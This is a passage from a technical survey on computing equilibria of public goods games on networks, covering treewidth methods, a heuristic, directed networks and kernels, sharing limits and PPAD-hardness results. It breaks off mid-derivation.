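The test examines n players for each of n + 1 values of k, so it takes time of order n².

In the earlier two-player game, A wants to match B and B wants to do the opposite of A. With k = 0, B is unwilling to abstain. With k = 1, A is unwilling to contribute alone or to abstain when B contributes. With k = 2, B is unwilling to contribute. The test confirms that the game has no equilibrium.

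If all players value the good equally and only their costs differ, a complete network always has an equilibrium. Yu and colleagues find one by adding players in order of cost, starting with the lowest, until the next player does not want to join. This takes on the order of n log n time for n players, most of it spent sorting the costs. Their three-player game with costs of 1, 2 and 3 has no equilibrium when the players are linked in a row. If the two ends are also linked to each other, the network is complete, and the players with costs of 1 and 2 contribute in equilibrium.

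The first equilibrium found this way may not have the highest welfare. To find the one that does, the algorithm compares welfare across every k for which an equilibrium exists. Everyone's benefit depends only on k, so the best equilibrium with k contributors is the one whose contributors have the lowest total cost.

### Networks that resemble trees

Treewidth measures how close a network is to a tree. To define it, put the players into overlapping groups, called bags, and connect the bags in a tree so that

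- every player is in at least one bag,
- any two linked players are together in at least one bag, and
- the bags that contain any given player form a connected part of the tree.

The width of this arrangement is the size of the largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. A tree has treewidth 1, because each bag can hold just two linked players. A ring has treewidth 2, because one player can stay in every bag while the others appear in neighbouring pairs. Yang and Wang mistakenly give 3 for rings. A complete network has treewidth n − 1.

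Yang and Wang extend the tables from single players to bags. Each entry specifies the action of every player in the bag and how many contributing neighbours each has among the players the algorithm has already processed. The algorithm moves towards the root by adding a player to the bag, removing one, or merging two branches. By the time it removes a player, it has reached all their neighbours, so it can check whether their action is a best response.

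When two branches merge, the algorithm must add each player's counts from the two branches. Yang and Wang's printed rule instead uses the same count for both branches and the merged bag, so a player with one contributing neighbour in each branch is counted as having one instead of two. Maiti and Dey handle the merge correctly, so the result still holds.

With treewidth k and at most Δ links per player, a table has at most (2(Δ + 1))^(k+1) entries. For k = 3, this bound is 1.6 billion if a player can be linked to all 99 others, and 10,000 if nobody has more than four links. For any fixed treewidth, the running time is polynomial in n.

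Yang and Wang use similar tables to find the profile with the highest welfare, which need not be an equilibrium. Combining the two approaches, by storing the highest welfare for each entry and keeping the best-response check, gives the best equilibrium. The tables can be much smaller for the best-shot game, because it matters only whether a player has a contributing neighbour. Each player in a bag either contributes, abstains and has a contributing neighbour among the players already processed, or abstains and has none, so there are at most 3^(k+1) entries even if some players have many links. The best equilibrium of this game, which is very hard to approximate in general, is therefore easy to find on networks of small treewidth.

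### Treewidth in general graphical games

In a graphical game, a player's payoff may depend on which neighbours contribute as well as on how many. *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields* had already proved that pure equilibria of such games are easy to find when treewidth is bounded. But "easy" is relative to the length of the input, which is much longer for a graphical game than for a public goods game. A graphical game needs a payoff for each of the 2^(Δ+1) combinations of actions by a player and its Δ neighbours. For the centre of a star with 100 players, that is about 10³⁰ payoffs, whereas a public goods game needs about 100 numbers for the same player.

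Bounded treewidth is also necessary in one sense. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Jiang, 2010) considers classes of networks in which only a limited number of players can affect any one player. If links are two-way and payoffs are arbitrary, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is easy for such a class only if its treewidth is bounded, under standard complexity assumptions. The result doesn't cover complete networks, because they have no limit on the number of links per player. The problem can still be easy on every network for particular payoff rules, such as best-shot.

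A 2015 paper by Thomas and van Leeuwen claimed an algorithm for graphical games whose running time has treewidth in the exponent but not the number of links per player. Lampis and Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, found a serious flaw in that algorithm and proved that one of this kind is unlikely to exist. They also improved the older method, which takes about 2^((Δ+1)k) steps when players have two actions, where k is the treewidth and Δ is the maximum number of links per player. Their version reduces Δ + 1 to 2Δ/3 + 1, rounded down. For treewidth 3 and 12 links per player, this lowers the number of steps from about 550 billion to 134 million, ignoring polynomial factors. A public goods game on the same network needs tables of at most 456,976 entries, because storing the number of contributors takes much less space than storing their identities.

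All these results concern pure equilibria; mixed equilibria of graphical games can be PPAD-hard to find even at treewidth 2.

### Groups with the same neighbours

Bounded treewidth covers trees but not complete networks. Yang and Wang give a second algorithm that covers both, using critical cliques. A critical clique is a group of players who are all linked to one another and have the same neighbours outside the group. It must also be impossible to add another player without breaking these conditions. Every player belongs to exactly one critical clique, possibly alone. Shrinking each clique to a point gives the critical clique graph, in which two points are linked if the members of the two cliques are linked.

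The algorithm runs in polynomial time if this graph is a forest, meaning that it has no cycles. It works through the groups as the tree algorithm works through players. For each group, it builds a table of the possible combinations of the number of contributors in the group, in its parent group and in its child groups combined. These numbers determine how many contributing neighbours each member has, so the algorithm can check whether a combination can be part of an equilibrium with a count like the one for complete networks. Each table has at most about n³ entries.

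An example is an organisation whose teams form a hierarchy, where employees are linked to everyone in their own team, the team above and the teams below. If each team has ten members, two adjacent teams form a complete network of 20 players, so the treewidth is at least 19 and the tables for bags would be very large. The critical clique graph, however, is just the hierarchy of teams. Treewidth works better on a ring of at least four players, because the ring has treewidth 2 but its critical clique graph is the ring itself.

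### Which measures of a network help

A running time that is polynomial for each fixed treewidth is a weak guarantee, because the power of n may rise with the treewidth. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for a measure k if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) steps times a power of the input size, where f(k) may grow quickly but the power does not depend on k. A problem is W[1]-hard for k if an FPT algorithm for it would also give one for finding k mutually linked players in a network, and theorists think no such algorithm exists. W[2]-hardness is similar evidence against an FPT algorithm, based on the problem of finding a dominating set of k players.

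Maiti and Dey classify the existence problem by several measures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Links in excess of a tree, d | FPT, about 4^d |
| Links missing from a complete network, d | FPT, about 4^d |
| Fewest players who together touch every link, v | FPT, about 2^v, if nobody is ever indifferent |
| Treewidth and largest number of links, together | FPT |
| Treewidth alone | W[1]-hard |
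| Number of contributors, or of abstainers, in the equilibrium | W[2]-hard |
| Largest number of links | NP-complete even if everyone has three |
| Largest distance between two players | NP-complete even at two links |

If a network has d more links than a tree, removing d suitable links leaves a tree, and at most 2d players were at the ends of the removed links. The algorithm tries every combination of actions for these players, at most 4^d in total. For each combination, it adjusts their payoffs for contributions across the removed links and runs the tree algorithm with their actions fixed. A ring has one excess link, so it needs four runs. For nearly complete networks, a similar method tries every combination of actions for the players who lack a link and applies the counting test to the others.

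For the third measure, suppose every link includes at least one of a set of v players. The other players are linked only to these v, so fixing the v players' actions determines everyone else's best action, and it is enough to try all 2^v combinations. If some of the other players are indifferent, however, their actions are not determined. Lampis and Lu use this to prove that for graphical games with ties, the problem is W[1]-hard even with v as the parameter.

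The proof for treewidth also relies on ties. Maiti and Dey start from the problem of selecting links in a network so that the number selected at each point is on that point's list of allowed numbers. They represent each link by a player who is always indifferent and each point by a player who wants to contribute only if the number is allowed. The proof also covers pathwidth, for which the bags must form a row, and treedepth, which is even more restrictive.

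Limiting the number of contributors does not help much either. If players want to contribute when no neighbour does and are indifferent otherwise, the equilibria are exactly the dominating sets. Finding an equilibrium with at most k contributors then means finding a dominating set of at most k players. Trying every group of up to k players takes about n^k steps.

The distance in the last row is low because the proof by Yu and colleagues adds a player who is linked to everyone. Social networks also typically have small distances, so this result removes one reason to hope that equilibria are easy to find on them.

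Most of these obstacles remain when all players have the same payoffs. Maiti and Dey convert a game with different players into one with identical players by giving each original player a different number of extra neighbours who always contribute. One long best-response pattern can then contain every original player's rule, each in a different part of the pattern. The converted problem is still W[1]-hard for treewidth and is NP-complete even if no player has more than nine neighbours. However, identical players always have a pure equilibrium on rows, rings and complete networks, though it may be one in which nobody contributes.

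### A heuristic for general networks

Yu and colleagues propose a heuristic for networks that fit none of the easy cases. It looks for an approximate pure equilibrium with a small ε, as follows:

1. Start from a random profile, and stop if it is an equilibrium.
2. Let all players revise one at a time in a fixed order, each switching to their best action or tossing a coin if indifferent. Repeat this for a set number of passes, and compute before each pass how much any player could gain by switching.
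3. Return to the profile with the lowest such ε, which may be the starting one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps from there until the profile stops changing or a maximum number of rounds is reached.

This heuristic runs best-response dynamics and records the best profile seen so far. It may miss an equilibrium that exists, and there is no bound on the ε it ends with.

For example, a third player C could join the two-player game, linked to both A and B. Contributing costs each player 1/2. The first, second and third contributions are worth 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 to A, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 to B, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to C. The only equilibrium is for all three to contribute. If nobody contributes at first and the players revise in the order A, B, C, then B starts contributing in the first pass. In the second pass A starts and B stops, and in the third A stops and B starts again. A and B are never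 both contributing when C revises, so C never contributes. Somebody can always gain 0.1, so the heuristic returns the starting profile with ε = 0.1. It gives the same ε from every starting profile in which C abstains, which is half of all profiles. The counting test for complete networks finds the equilibrium immediately.

More passes would not help here because, when no player is indifferent, each pass is determined by the one before, so the heuristic follows a single path from its random start. Restarting from several random profiles, or changing the order in which players revise, would make it more robust with little extra computation.

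### Experiments with the heuristic

Yu and colleagues tested the heuristic on a Facebook network with, by their count, 4,093 players and 88,234 links, an average of about 43 neighbors per player. A tree with that many players would have over 84,000 fewer links, so the exact method for nearly tree-like networks is not feasible. They drew costs at random between 0 and 1 and gave each player either a convex benefit function or a concave one, under which each further contribution adds less than the last. They varied the share of convex players and simulated 1,000 games for each mix.

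The formulas they print contain minus signs that would make benefits fall as more players contribute. They presumably used α·x^β for convex players and a logarithmic function for concave ones, with α between 0.1 and 0.9 and β between 1.2 and 2, and multiplied each function by a random factor between 0 and 1.

When all players were convex or all were concave, the heuristic always found an exact equilibrium, as expected, because the potential function φ described earlier applies to the concave case and a similar function applies to the convex one.

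Yu and colleagues used only these two cases on their artificial networks, three scale-free and three "small-world", so those runs are more informative about behaviour in equilibrium than about the heuristic. On scale-free networks with more hubs, more convex players contributed, but fewer concave players did, because hubs make free riding easier.

The mixed populations test the heuristic best, since a pure equilibrium need not exist there. The average ε was small, and even the outliers stayed below 0.02. But Yu and colleagues rescaled utilities to run from 0 to 1 before measuring ε, so these results are less impressive than they look. For example, the utility of a convex player with 43 links, β = 1.5 and both α and the random factor equal to 0.5 ranges over about 73 units, while contributing costs at most 1. If each player's utility was rescaled separately, as the wording suggests, even a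 contribution that brought this player no benefit would produce an ε of only about 0.014.

Yu and colleagues do not compare the heuristic with any other method, and they report neither running times nor the number of passes. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, because one pass checks each link twice, which takes about 176,000 steps on the Facebook network. How much the search contributes to the low ε is less clear. They could have shown this by measuring ε for the random starting profiles on the same scale. Tests on trees or complete networks would also have shown how often the heuristic misses an equilibrium that exists.

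## Directed networks

Many goods benefit only one of two neighbours, as when clean air blows downwind. A commuter can pick up colleagues who live along the route but don't pass the commuter's house, and a social media post reaches followers whom its author may not follow. López-Pintado (2013), in *Public goods in directed networks*, analysed public goods on networks where information flows one way, and Papadimitriou and Peng later studied how hard it is to compute equilibria of such games.

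In a directed network, a link from A to B means that B benefits if A contributes. A two-way link counts as two links, one in each direction. In the best-shot game, a player contributes exactly when nobody who links to them contributes.

### A ring of three players

Suppose A has a link to B, B to C, and C to A. If A contributes, B has access and abstains. C then lacks access and contributes, so A should stop. If A abstains, B contributes and C abstains, so A lacks access and should start. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium on any one-way ring, contributors and free riders have to alternate, so there are two such equilibria if the number of players is even and none if it is odd.

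Best-response dynamics on the ring of three never end. At first, only A contributes. Then C starts, A stops, B starts, C stops, A starts and B stops, which restores the original profile. Each switch benefits the player who makes it, so no function of the profile can increase with every improving switch. The potential function φ fails here because a one-way link between two contributors gives only one of them a reason to stop.

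*Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2021) describes the same cycle in a game with continuous effort. There the ring does have an equilibrium, in which everyone provides half a unit, but players who start with efforts of 1, 0 and 0 can cycle forever without approaching it.

### Equilibria as kernels

A kernel is a set of players with no links between them, such that every player outside the set receives a link from someone inside it. The kernels are exactly the sets of contributors in pure equilibria. Members get no access to the good from one another, so they must contribute, while everyone else can free-ride. Graph theorists usually draw the arrows the other way, towards the kernel. Francis, Hell and Jacob (2021), in *On the Kernel and Related Problems in Interval Digraphs*, call the set a "solution" when the arrows point outwards, as they do here.

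If all links are two-way, the kernels are the maximal independent sets, so at least one kernel exists. A one-way network also has maximal independent sets, but they need not be kernels. On the ring of three, A alone is a maximal independent set because both other players are linked to A. It is not a kernel because the link between A and C runs from C to A, so A's contribution does not reach C.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced kernels in 1944, and Václav Chvátal proved in 1973 that deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete. The hardness result for the best-shot game on directed networks therefore predates the study of public goods on networks. Francis and colleagues report that Aviezri Fraenkel later showed the problem remains NP-complete on networks that can be drawn with no links crossing, even if no player has more than three links in total or two in either direction.

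### Networks that have an equilibrium

If a network has no directed rings, some player has no incoming links and must contribute. Everyone who receives a link from that player free-rides. We can remove all these players and repeat with the rest. Every step is forced, so there is exactly one equilibrium. For example, if each city on a river can clean the water only for the next city downstream, the first, third, fifth and so on contribute. If cleaning benefits all cities downstream, only the first contributes.

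This method works for some of the subject's motivating examples. There are no directed rings if the wind always blows the same way, or if all commuters drive to the same office and pick up only people who live closer to it. But social media users can easily follow one another in a ring.

The method also helps when a network has only a few directed cycles. Banderier, Le Bars and Ravelomanana, in *Generating Functions For Kernels of Digraphs (Enumeration & Asymptotics for Nim Games)*, suggest fixing the actions of p players whose removal would break every cycle, working out everyone else's, and checking that all the actions are consistent. There are 2^p combinations to try, and each gives at most one equilibrium.

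Moses Richardson proved in 1946 that an equilibrium exists whenever there are no *odd* directed rings. The procedure for finding one starts with a strongly connected part of the network, meaning one in which every player can reach every other along the links, that has no links entering from outside. If this part is a single player, that player contributes. Otherwise, since it has no odd rings, its players split into two groups with every link running between the groups. One group contributes, and everyone in the other then has access because each has an incoming link from a contributor. The procedure removes this part and everyone else its contributors serve, then repeats on the remaining network.

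A network with an odd ring can still have an equilibrium. *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) gives an example of a network that contains a ring of five and has a kernel made up of a single player. Langlois and Meunier (2025), in *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs*, discuss a theorem by Hortensia Galeana-Sánchez and Víctor Neumann-Lara that guarantees a kernel if every odd ring has at least two extra links between its members that start at consecutive players. They extend the theorem to more networks but report that nobody has published an algorithm to go with it. So even when an equilibrium is certain to exist, there may be no known fast way to find it.

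Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* that making one-way links two-way can create equilibria but never destroys them. Existing equilibria survive because free riders keep their access and contributors still have no links to one another. In the ring of three, also giving B a link to A creates an equilibrium in which B contributes alone.

Two-way links improve welfare in the best equilibrium but can lower it in the worst, contrary to Huang and colleagues' conclusion that they unambiguously improve welfare in equilibrium. Suppose the centre of a star benefits 99 outer players but they do not benefit the centre. In the only equilibrium, the centre alone contributes, and welfare at c = 1/2 is 0.995. If the links are made two-way, there is a second equilibrium in which all the outer players contribute and welfare is 0.505.

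Large random networks almost always have an equilibrium if they are dense. Suppose each possible one-way link is present with probability p. A given set of k players is then a kernel with probability

(1 − p)^(k(k − 1)) · [1 − (1 − p)^k]^(n − k).

The first factor is the probability that there are no links within the set, and the second is the probability that everyone outside receives at least one link from it. Summing over all sets gives the average number of equilibria. For p = 1/2, it is about 5.7 with 100 players and about 25 with 1,000. Wenceslas Fernandez de la Vega proved in 1990 that, for any fixed p, the probability that a network has an equilibrium tends to 1 as n grows, which a high average alone does not prove. With p = 1/2 and 1,000 players, however, each player has about 500 incoming links. Social networks are much sparser, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

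### The reduction from satisfiability

Papadimitriou and Peng give their own proof that deciding existence is NP-complete, starting from formulas with three literals per clause. It uses a path for each variable, and an "or" gadget and an odd ring for each clause. One can put these together as follows:

- **The path.** Each player has a link to the next, and the second also has a link back to the first. Exactly one of the first two contributes, and each later player does the opposite of the player before. Either all the odd-numbered players contribute, which stands for "true", or all the even-numbered ones do, which stands for "false". The path can be long enough to provide a separate player for every clause that contains the variable or its negation.
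- **The "or" gadget.** One player receives links from the players who represent the clause's three literals, and so contributes only if all three are false. A second player receives a link only from the first and does the opposite. The second player therefore contributes exactly when the clause is true.
- **The odd ring.** One member of a ring of three also receives a link from the second player of the "or" gadget. If the clause is true, this member abstains, the next contributes and the third abstains. If the clause is false, the ring gets no help from outside and cannot settle.

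The game thus has a pure equilibrium exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. For a formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses, the game has at most 440 players.

The construction depends on one-way links. The path influences the gadget and the gadget influences the ring, but nothing in the ring influences the variables. If the links were two-way, a ring member who contributed would also give the gadget's second player access to the good, and that player could then stop contributing.

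### Which payoffs are easy

Papadimitriou and Peng also classify the games in which all players follow the same best-response pattern T(0), T(1), T(2), …, where T(m) is now the best action when m players with a link to the player contribute. Deciding whether any pure equilibrium exists, including one in which nobody contributes, is easy for three kinds of payoff:

- Flat payoffs, where the first contribution is not worth its cost. Nobody contributing is then an equilibrium.
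- Steep payoffs, where another contribution is always worth its cost. Everyone contributing is then an equilibrium.
- Alternating payoffs, where players contribute exactly when an even number of the players who could benefit them do. Linear equations decide the question, as on two-way networks, but they may have no solution.

The problem is NP-complete for all other payoffs. This is because any other pattern begins with 1 and contains a 0 but does not alternate throughout, so it must have two equal entries next to a different one somewhere: 1, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 1.

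Since T(0) = 1, players with no incoming links always contribute. If s of them link to another player, that player's best action depends on the entries from T(s) onwards. With the right s, a player with two further incoming links computes "and", "or" or the negation of one of these. The pattern also falls from 1 to 0 somewhere, so another choice of s gives a player who does the opposite of one other player. Such players can be combined to build any logical formula, and also a ring with an odd number of players that has an equilibrium only if the formula is true.

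This argument fails on a two-way network because the extra contributors would react to the player they were meant to influence. The table compares the two settings.

| Pattern | All links two-way | One-way links allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with 0 | nobody contributing is an equilibrium | the same |
| 1, 1, 1, … without end | everyone contributing is an equilibrium | the same |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … without end | always exists | easy to decide |
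| 1, …, 1, 0, 0, … (including best-shot) | always exists | NP-complete |
| Other finite patterns that begin with 1 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Other patterns that begin with 1 and have infinitely many 1s | some NP-complete, the rest open | NP-complete |

### Sharing with a limited number of others

Contributors cannot always share with everyone they are linked to, for example because a car has too few seats or a streaming account limits the number of users. In *Netflix Games* (Gerke, Gutin and colleagues, 2019), contributors with more than k neighbours choose k of them to share with. If links are two-way, a pure equilibrium still always exists, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one.

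A limit on sharing can even improve the best equilibrium. Gerke and colleagues illustrate this with a couple who each have three friends and can offer them lifts. The earlier network, in which two linked hubs each have ten outer players, shows the same effect. Without a limit, the best equilibrium has 11 contributors, because one hub free-rides on the other. If k = 10, each hub can share with its ten outer players and not with the other hub. Both hubs then contribute, and welfare at c = 1/2 rises from 0.75 to 0.955. But if k = 9, a contributing hub would leave out one of its outer players. That player would contribute and share with the hub, which would then stop contributing. In the only equilibrium, all 20 outer players contribute, and welfare is 0.545.

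In *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing*, Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues study the same limit on directed networks. When k = 1 and everyone has at least one outgoing link, an equilibrium divides the players into groups, each with one free rider and one or more contributors who all share with that free rider. Deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete in general.

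On a strongly connected network, though, the problem is easy for k = 1. An equilibrium exists exactly when some strongly connected part of the network, possibly all of it, has an even number of players. The ring of three has no such part. If B also gets a link to A, A and B form a strongly connected part with two players, and there is an equilibrium in which B and C both share with A. Without the limit, B could serve both A and C, so one contributor would be enough.

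For every k of at least 2, the problem is NP-complete even on strongly connected networks. The proof reduces from the problem of choosing r elements from a collection so that each triple in a given list contains at least one of them. It represents each triple and each element by a player. Each triple player always contributes and shares with k players. Of these, k − 1 have no other source of the good, which leaves one place for an element in the triple. Element players who get a place free-ride, and the others contribute.

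The proof then adds k players for each element that is supposed to contribute. Only the elements can serve these players, and small rings prevent the players from contributing. With six elements, r = 2 and k = 2, there are eight added players, so at least four elements must contribute and at most two can free-ride. Every triple has given a place to one of its elements, so the free-riding elements form a solution to the original problem.

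Deligkas and colleagues also state that an equilibrium exists if every strongly connected part with no outgoing links is either a single player or contains an even ring. Their proof covers only k = 1, and the condition is not sufficient for larger k. Every network in their hardness proof is strongly connected and contains a ring of four players, but some of these networks have no equilibrium.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

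Deligkas and colleagues measure how much is lost because players act in their own interest by comparing equilibria with the smallest number of contributors a planner could enforce while giving everyone access. The price of anarchy is the number of contributors in the worst equilibrium divided by this minimum. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. Each is the supremum of its ratio over all networks that have a pure equilibrium.

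The price of anarchy is exactly k + 1. It cannot be higher, because an equilibrium among n players has at most n contributors, and a planner needs at least n/(k + 1), since each contributor serves at most k others. The ratio can come close to k + 1. Suppose 300 players are all linked to one another and k = 2. In the worst equilibrium, 298 players contribute and all share with the same two free riders. A planner would need only 100 contributors, so the ratio is 2.98.

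Even the best equilibrium can have more contributors than necessary. Suppose k = 2 and a root has links to two players, each of whom has links to two more. The root has no incoming links and must contribute, so the two players in the middle free-ride and the four at the bottom have to contribute. This is the only equilibrium, and it has five contributors. A planner would need only three, the root and the two middle players. The ratio is 5/3, and with five levels it is 21/11. As the number of levels grows, the ratio approaches 2, or k in general.

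| k | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | between 2 and 2.33 | 3 |
| 3 | between 3 and 3.25 | 4 |
| 10 | between 10 and 10.09 | 11 |

The upper bound on the price of stability is k + 1/(k + 1), and Deligkas and colleagues conjecture that the true value is k. They prove this for k = 1, where the best equilibrium has no more contributors than a planner would need.

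These ratios compare numbers of contributors, and the differences in welfare are smaller. In the tree with seven players, welfare at c = 1/2 is 0.643 in equilibrium and 0.786 under the planner. In very deep trees with k = 10, the equilibrium has about ten times as many contributors as necessary, but welfare is only 1.75 times as high under the planner as in equilibrium (0.955 against 0.545).

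## Mixed and approximate equilibria

The directed ring of three has no pure equilibrium, but it has a mixed one in which each player contributes with probability 1 − c. As with two linked players, this probability makes everyone indifferent between contributing and not contributing. The ring has no other equilibrium, because if one player acted with certainty, the others would have to as well, and the equilibrium would be pure.

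This equilibrium is wasteful because each player's expected utility is the same as if everybody contributed. At c = 1/2, welfare is 0.5, compared with 0.667 if two players contribute. On a ring of 99 players, they are as badly off as if all 99 contributed, although 50 contributors would be enough. The ratio of these two numbers approaches 2 as odd rings get longer. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* shows that the price of stability for mixed equilibria is k + 1 when each contributor can share with k others. For k = 1 this is 2, compared with 1 for pure equilibria.

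An exact mixed equilibrium is also easy to find if every player has the same number d of sources (players with links to that player). If everyone abstains with probability c^(1/d), all d of a player's sources abstain with probability c, so the player is indifferent between contributing and abstaining. For d = 3 and c = 1/2, everyone contributes with probability 0.206. The problem can therefore be hard only in networks where players have different numbers of sources.

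### Exact equilibria

Let aⱼ be the probability that player j abstains, and let Pᵢ be the product of aⱼ over all sources j of player i. Pᵢ is the probability that player i lacks access if they abstain. Contributing gives an expected payoff of 1 − c and abstaining gives 1 − Pᵢ, so contributing is better by Pᵢ − c. In equilibrium, player i can randomise only if Pᵢ = c.

Logarithms turn these products into sums. We write aⱼ = c^(yⱼ) for every player who is not certain to contribute. A player with no certain contributor among their sources can randomise only if their sources' exponents add up to exactly 1. They can abstain for certain if the sum is at least 1, and contribute for certain if it is at most 1. Once we know which players contribute for certain, which abstain for certain and which randomise, we can find the exponents by linear programming. The hard part is finding the right division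 of the players among the 3ⁿ possibilities.

Do Dinh and Hollender ask whether every such game has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, and whether finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete, which would make it as hard as computing exact fixed points in general. Taking logarithms gives a partial answer. Nash's theorem guarantees that the linear program has a solution for some division of the players, and because its coefficients are whole numbers, it then also has a rational solution. Every game of this kind therefore has an equilibrium in which each player's probability of abstaining is either 0 or a rational power of c. The same exponents give an equilibrium for every c between 0 and 1. Some networks may still need irrational probabilities, but only simple roots, which makes FIXP-completeness unlikely.

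### Two measures of error

In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can raise their expected utility by more than ε by changing strategy. In a well-supported one, every action a player takes with positive probability has expected utility within ε of the best action's. A player may then randomise only if Pᵢ lies between c − ε and c + ε.

The second condition, being well supported, is stricter. Suppose A has a link to B, c = 1/2, A contributes for certain and B contributes with probability 0.1. A is already playing its best action. B would do better to abstain for certain, but would gain only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. This is therefore an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.05. It is well supported only for ε of at least 0.5, because contributing is 0.5 worse for B than abstaining.

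Every well-supported approximate equilibrium is also an ordinary one with the same ε. Converting an ordinary one into a well-supported one increases the error. Suppose nobody has more than d sources, and let t = √(dε). In an ordinary ε-approximate equilibrium, each player plays an action that is more than t worse than the other with probability at most ε/t. If every player drops such actions, each Pᵢ changes by at most dε/t = t, so the new profile is well supported with error 2t, or 2√(dε).

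### Generalized circuits and threshold games

Papadimitriou and Peng prove that finding a mixed equilibrium of the best-shot game on directed networks is PPAD-complete. Finding a well-supported approximate equilibrium remains PPAD-hard for some small ε, even if no player has more than three incoming or three outgoing links.

The proof starts from generalized circuits. Each variable in such a circuit is a number between 0 and 1, and each gate sets one variable to, for example, the sum, the difference or a comparison of two others, with an error of up to ε. Unlike an ordinary circuit, a generalized circuit may contain cycles, so one can't just compute the values in order. The task is to find values that satisfy every gate at once.

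Papadimitriou and Peng use what they call a threshold game as an intermediate step between the circuits and the best-shot game. Each player chooses a number between 0 and 1, which must be close to 1 if the sources' numbers add up to clearly less than 1/2, and close to 0 if they add up to clearly more. According to Do Dinh and Hollender, public goods games are a multiplicative version of threshold games. The exponents yⱼ show the resemblance, since a player's best action depends on whether the exponents add up to more or less than 1.

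The proof does not specify how small ε must be, because it relies on Aviad Rubinstein's hardness theorem for generalized circuits, which doesn't either. Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and Themistoklis Melissourgos later proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a threshold game is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/6. Papadimitriou and Peng's reduction to the best-shot game loses a factor of 8, so at c = 1/2 the problem is hard for every ε below 1/48, or about 0.021.

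This approach cannot give a stronger result, because a simple algorithm finds approximate equilibria of threshold games with ε = 1/6. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) prove that generalized circuits are also solvable in polynomial time from ε = 1/6 upwards, and that solving them is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6. Do Dinh and Hollender bypassed both problems to get a stronger result for the best-shot game.

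### Hardness for every non-trivial error

They start from a problem called Pure-Circuit, which Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos introduced and proved PPAD-complete. Each node of the circuit has the value 0, 1 or "undecided", and is the output of exactly one gate. Two kinds of gate are enough:

- A NOR gate has two inputs and one output. If both inputs are 0, the output must be 1. If at least one input is 1, the output must be 0. In all other cases the output may have any value.
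- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must equal it. If the input is undecided, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

PURIFY gates prevent us from leaving every node undecided, which we could do if there were only NOR gates. For example, suppose a PURIFY gate has input u and outputs v and w, and a NOR gate has inputs v and w and output u. If u is 0, then v and w are 0 and the NOR gate requires u to be 1. If u is 1, then v and w are 1 and the NOR gate requires u to be 0. So u must be undecided, and the PURIFY gate then requires at least one of v and w to be 0 or 1. One solution is to set w to 0 and leave u and v undecided.

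The reduction turns each node into a player. Contributing with certainty represents 1, abstaining with certainty represents 0, and randomising represents undecided. For a NOR gate, the two input players each have a link to the output player. If both input players abstain, contributing is better for the output player by 1 − c. If either contributes, abstaining is better by c. If ε is below both c and 1 − c, the output player must therefore take the correct action in both cases in a well-supported equilibrium. By the same argument, a player with a single input player does the opposite of that input player whenever the input player acts with certainty.

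A PURIFY gate with input u and outputs v and w needs extra players h₁, h₂, …, h₂ₗ₊₁ and g. A chain of links runs from u through h₁, h₂, …, h₂ₗ₊₁ to w. Player g receives links from u and every even-numbered h player, and has a link to v.

If u plays a pure strategy, each player in the chain does the opposite of the one before, so the even-numbered players and w match u. All of g's sources also match u, so g does the opposite of u, and v matches u. Both outputs are therefore correct.

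If u randomises, the gadget must prevent v and w from both randomising. Suppose w randomises. Its only source must then abstain with a probability between c − ε and c + ε. That source therefore randomises too, so the same holds for its own source, and so on back to u. Each of the l + 1 sources of g thus abstains with a probability of at most c + ε, so the probability that they all abstain is at most (c + ε)^(l + 1), which is below c − ε if l is large enough. Then g must abstain and v must contribute, both with certainty.

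It follows that an ε-well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find for every constant ε below min{c, 1 − c}. This threshold cannot be raised. If ε is at least c, everyone contributing is an equilibrium, because nobody can save more than c by stopping, and if ε is at least 1 − c, everyone abstaining is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain more than 1 − c by starting.

As ε approaches this limit, g needs more sources. At c = 1/2, two are enough for ε = 0.1, because 0.6² = 0.36 is below 0.4, but ε = 0.4 requires 22 and ε = 0.49 requires 459. This is why Do Dinh and Hollender ask whether, when the number of incoming links is limited, the problem stays hard for all these ε or an algorithm could do better.

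### Fixed and undecided players

In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos published algorithms that do better. The basic procedure fixes as many players as it can and treats the rest alike:

1. Start with every player undecided.
2. If all of a player's sources abstain, or the player has none, that player contributes.
3. If any source of a player contributes, that player abstains.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. Everyone still undecided then abstains with the same probability a.

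On a network without directed cycles, this procedure fixes every player's action and gives the pure equilibrium. It is fast on any network because it fixes each player's action at most once.

In a network of seven players with c = 1/2, S has links to A and T, and A has a link to X. X, Y and Z form a ring, with links from X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Z also has a link to T, and X and Y both have links to W. S contributes because it has no sources. A and T then abstain because one contributing source is enough, so T abstains whatever Z does. X has one abstaining source, A, and one undecided source, Z, so X stays undecided, as do Y, Z and W.

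The fixed players all have exactly the right action. An undecided player has no contributing source and at least one undecided source, since otherwise the procedure would have fixed that player. If the player has k undecided sources, the probability of lacking access after abstaining is aᵏ. With at most d sources per player, this lies between aᵈ and a. An undecided player's two actions therefore differ in value by at most a − c or c − aᵈ, whichever is larger. The best choice of a makes these equal:

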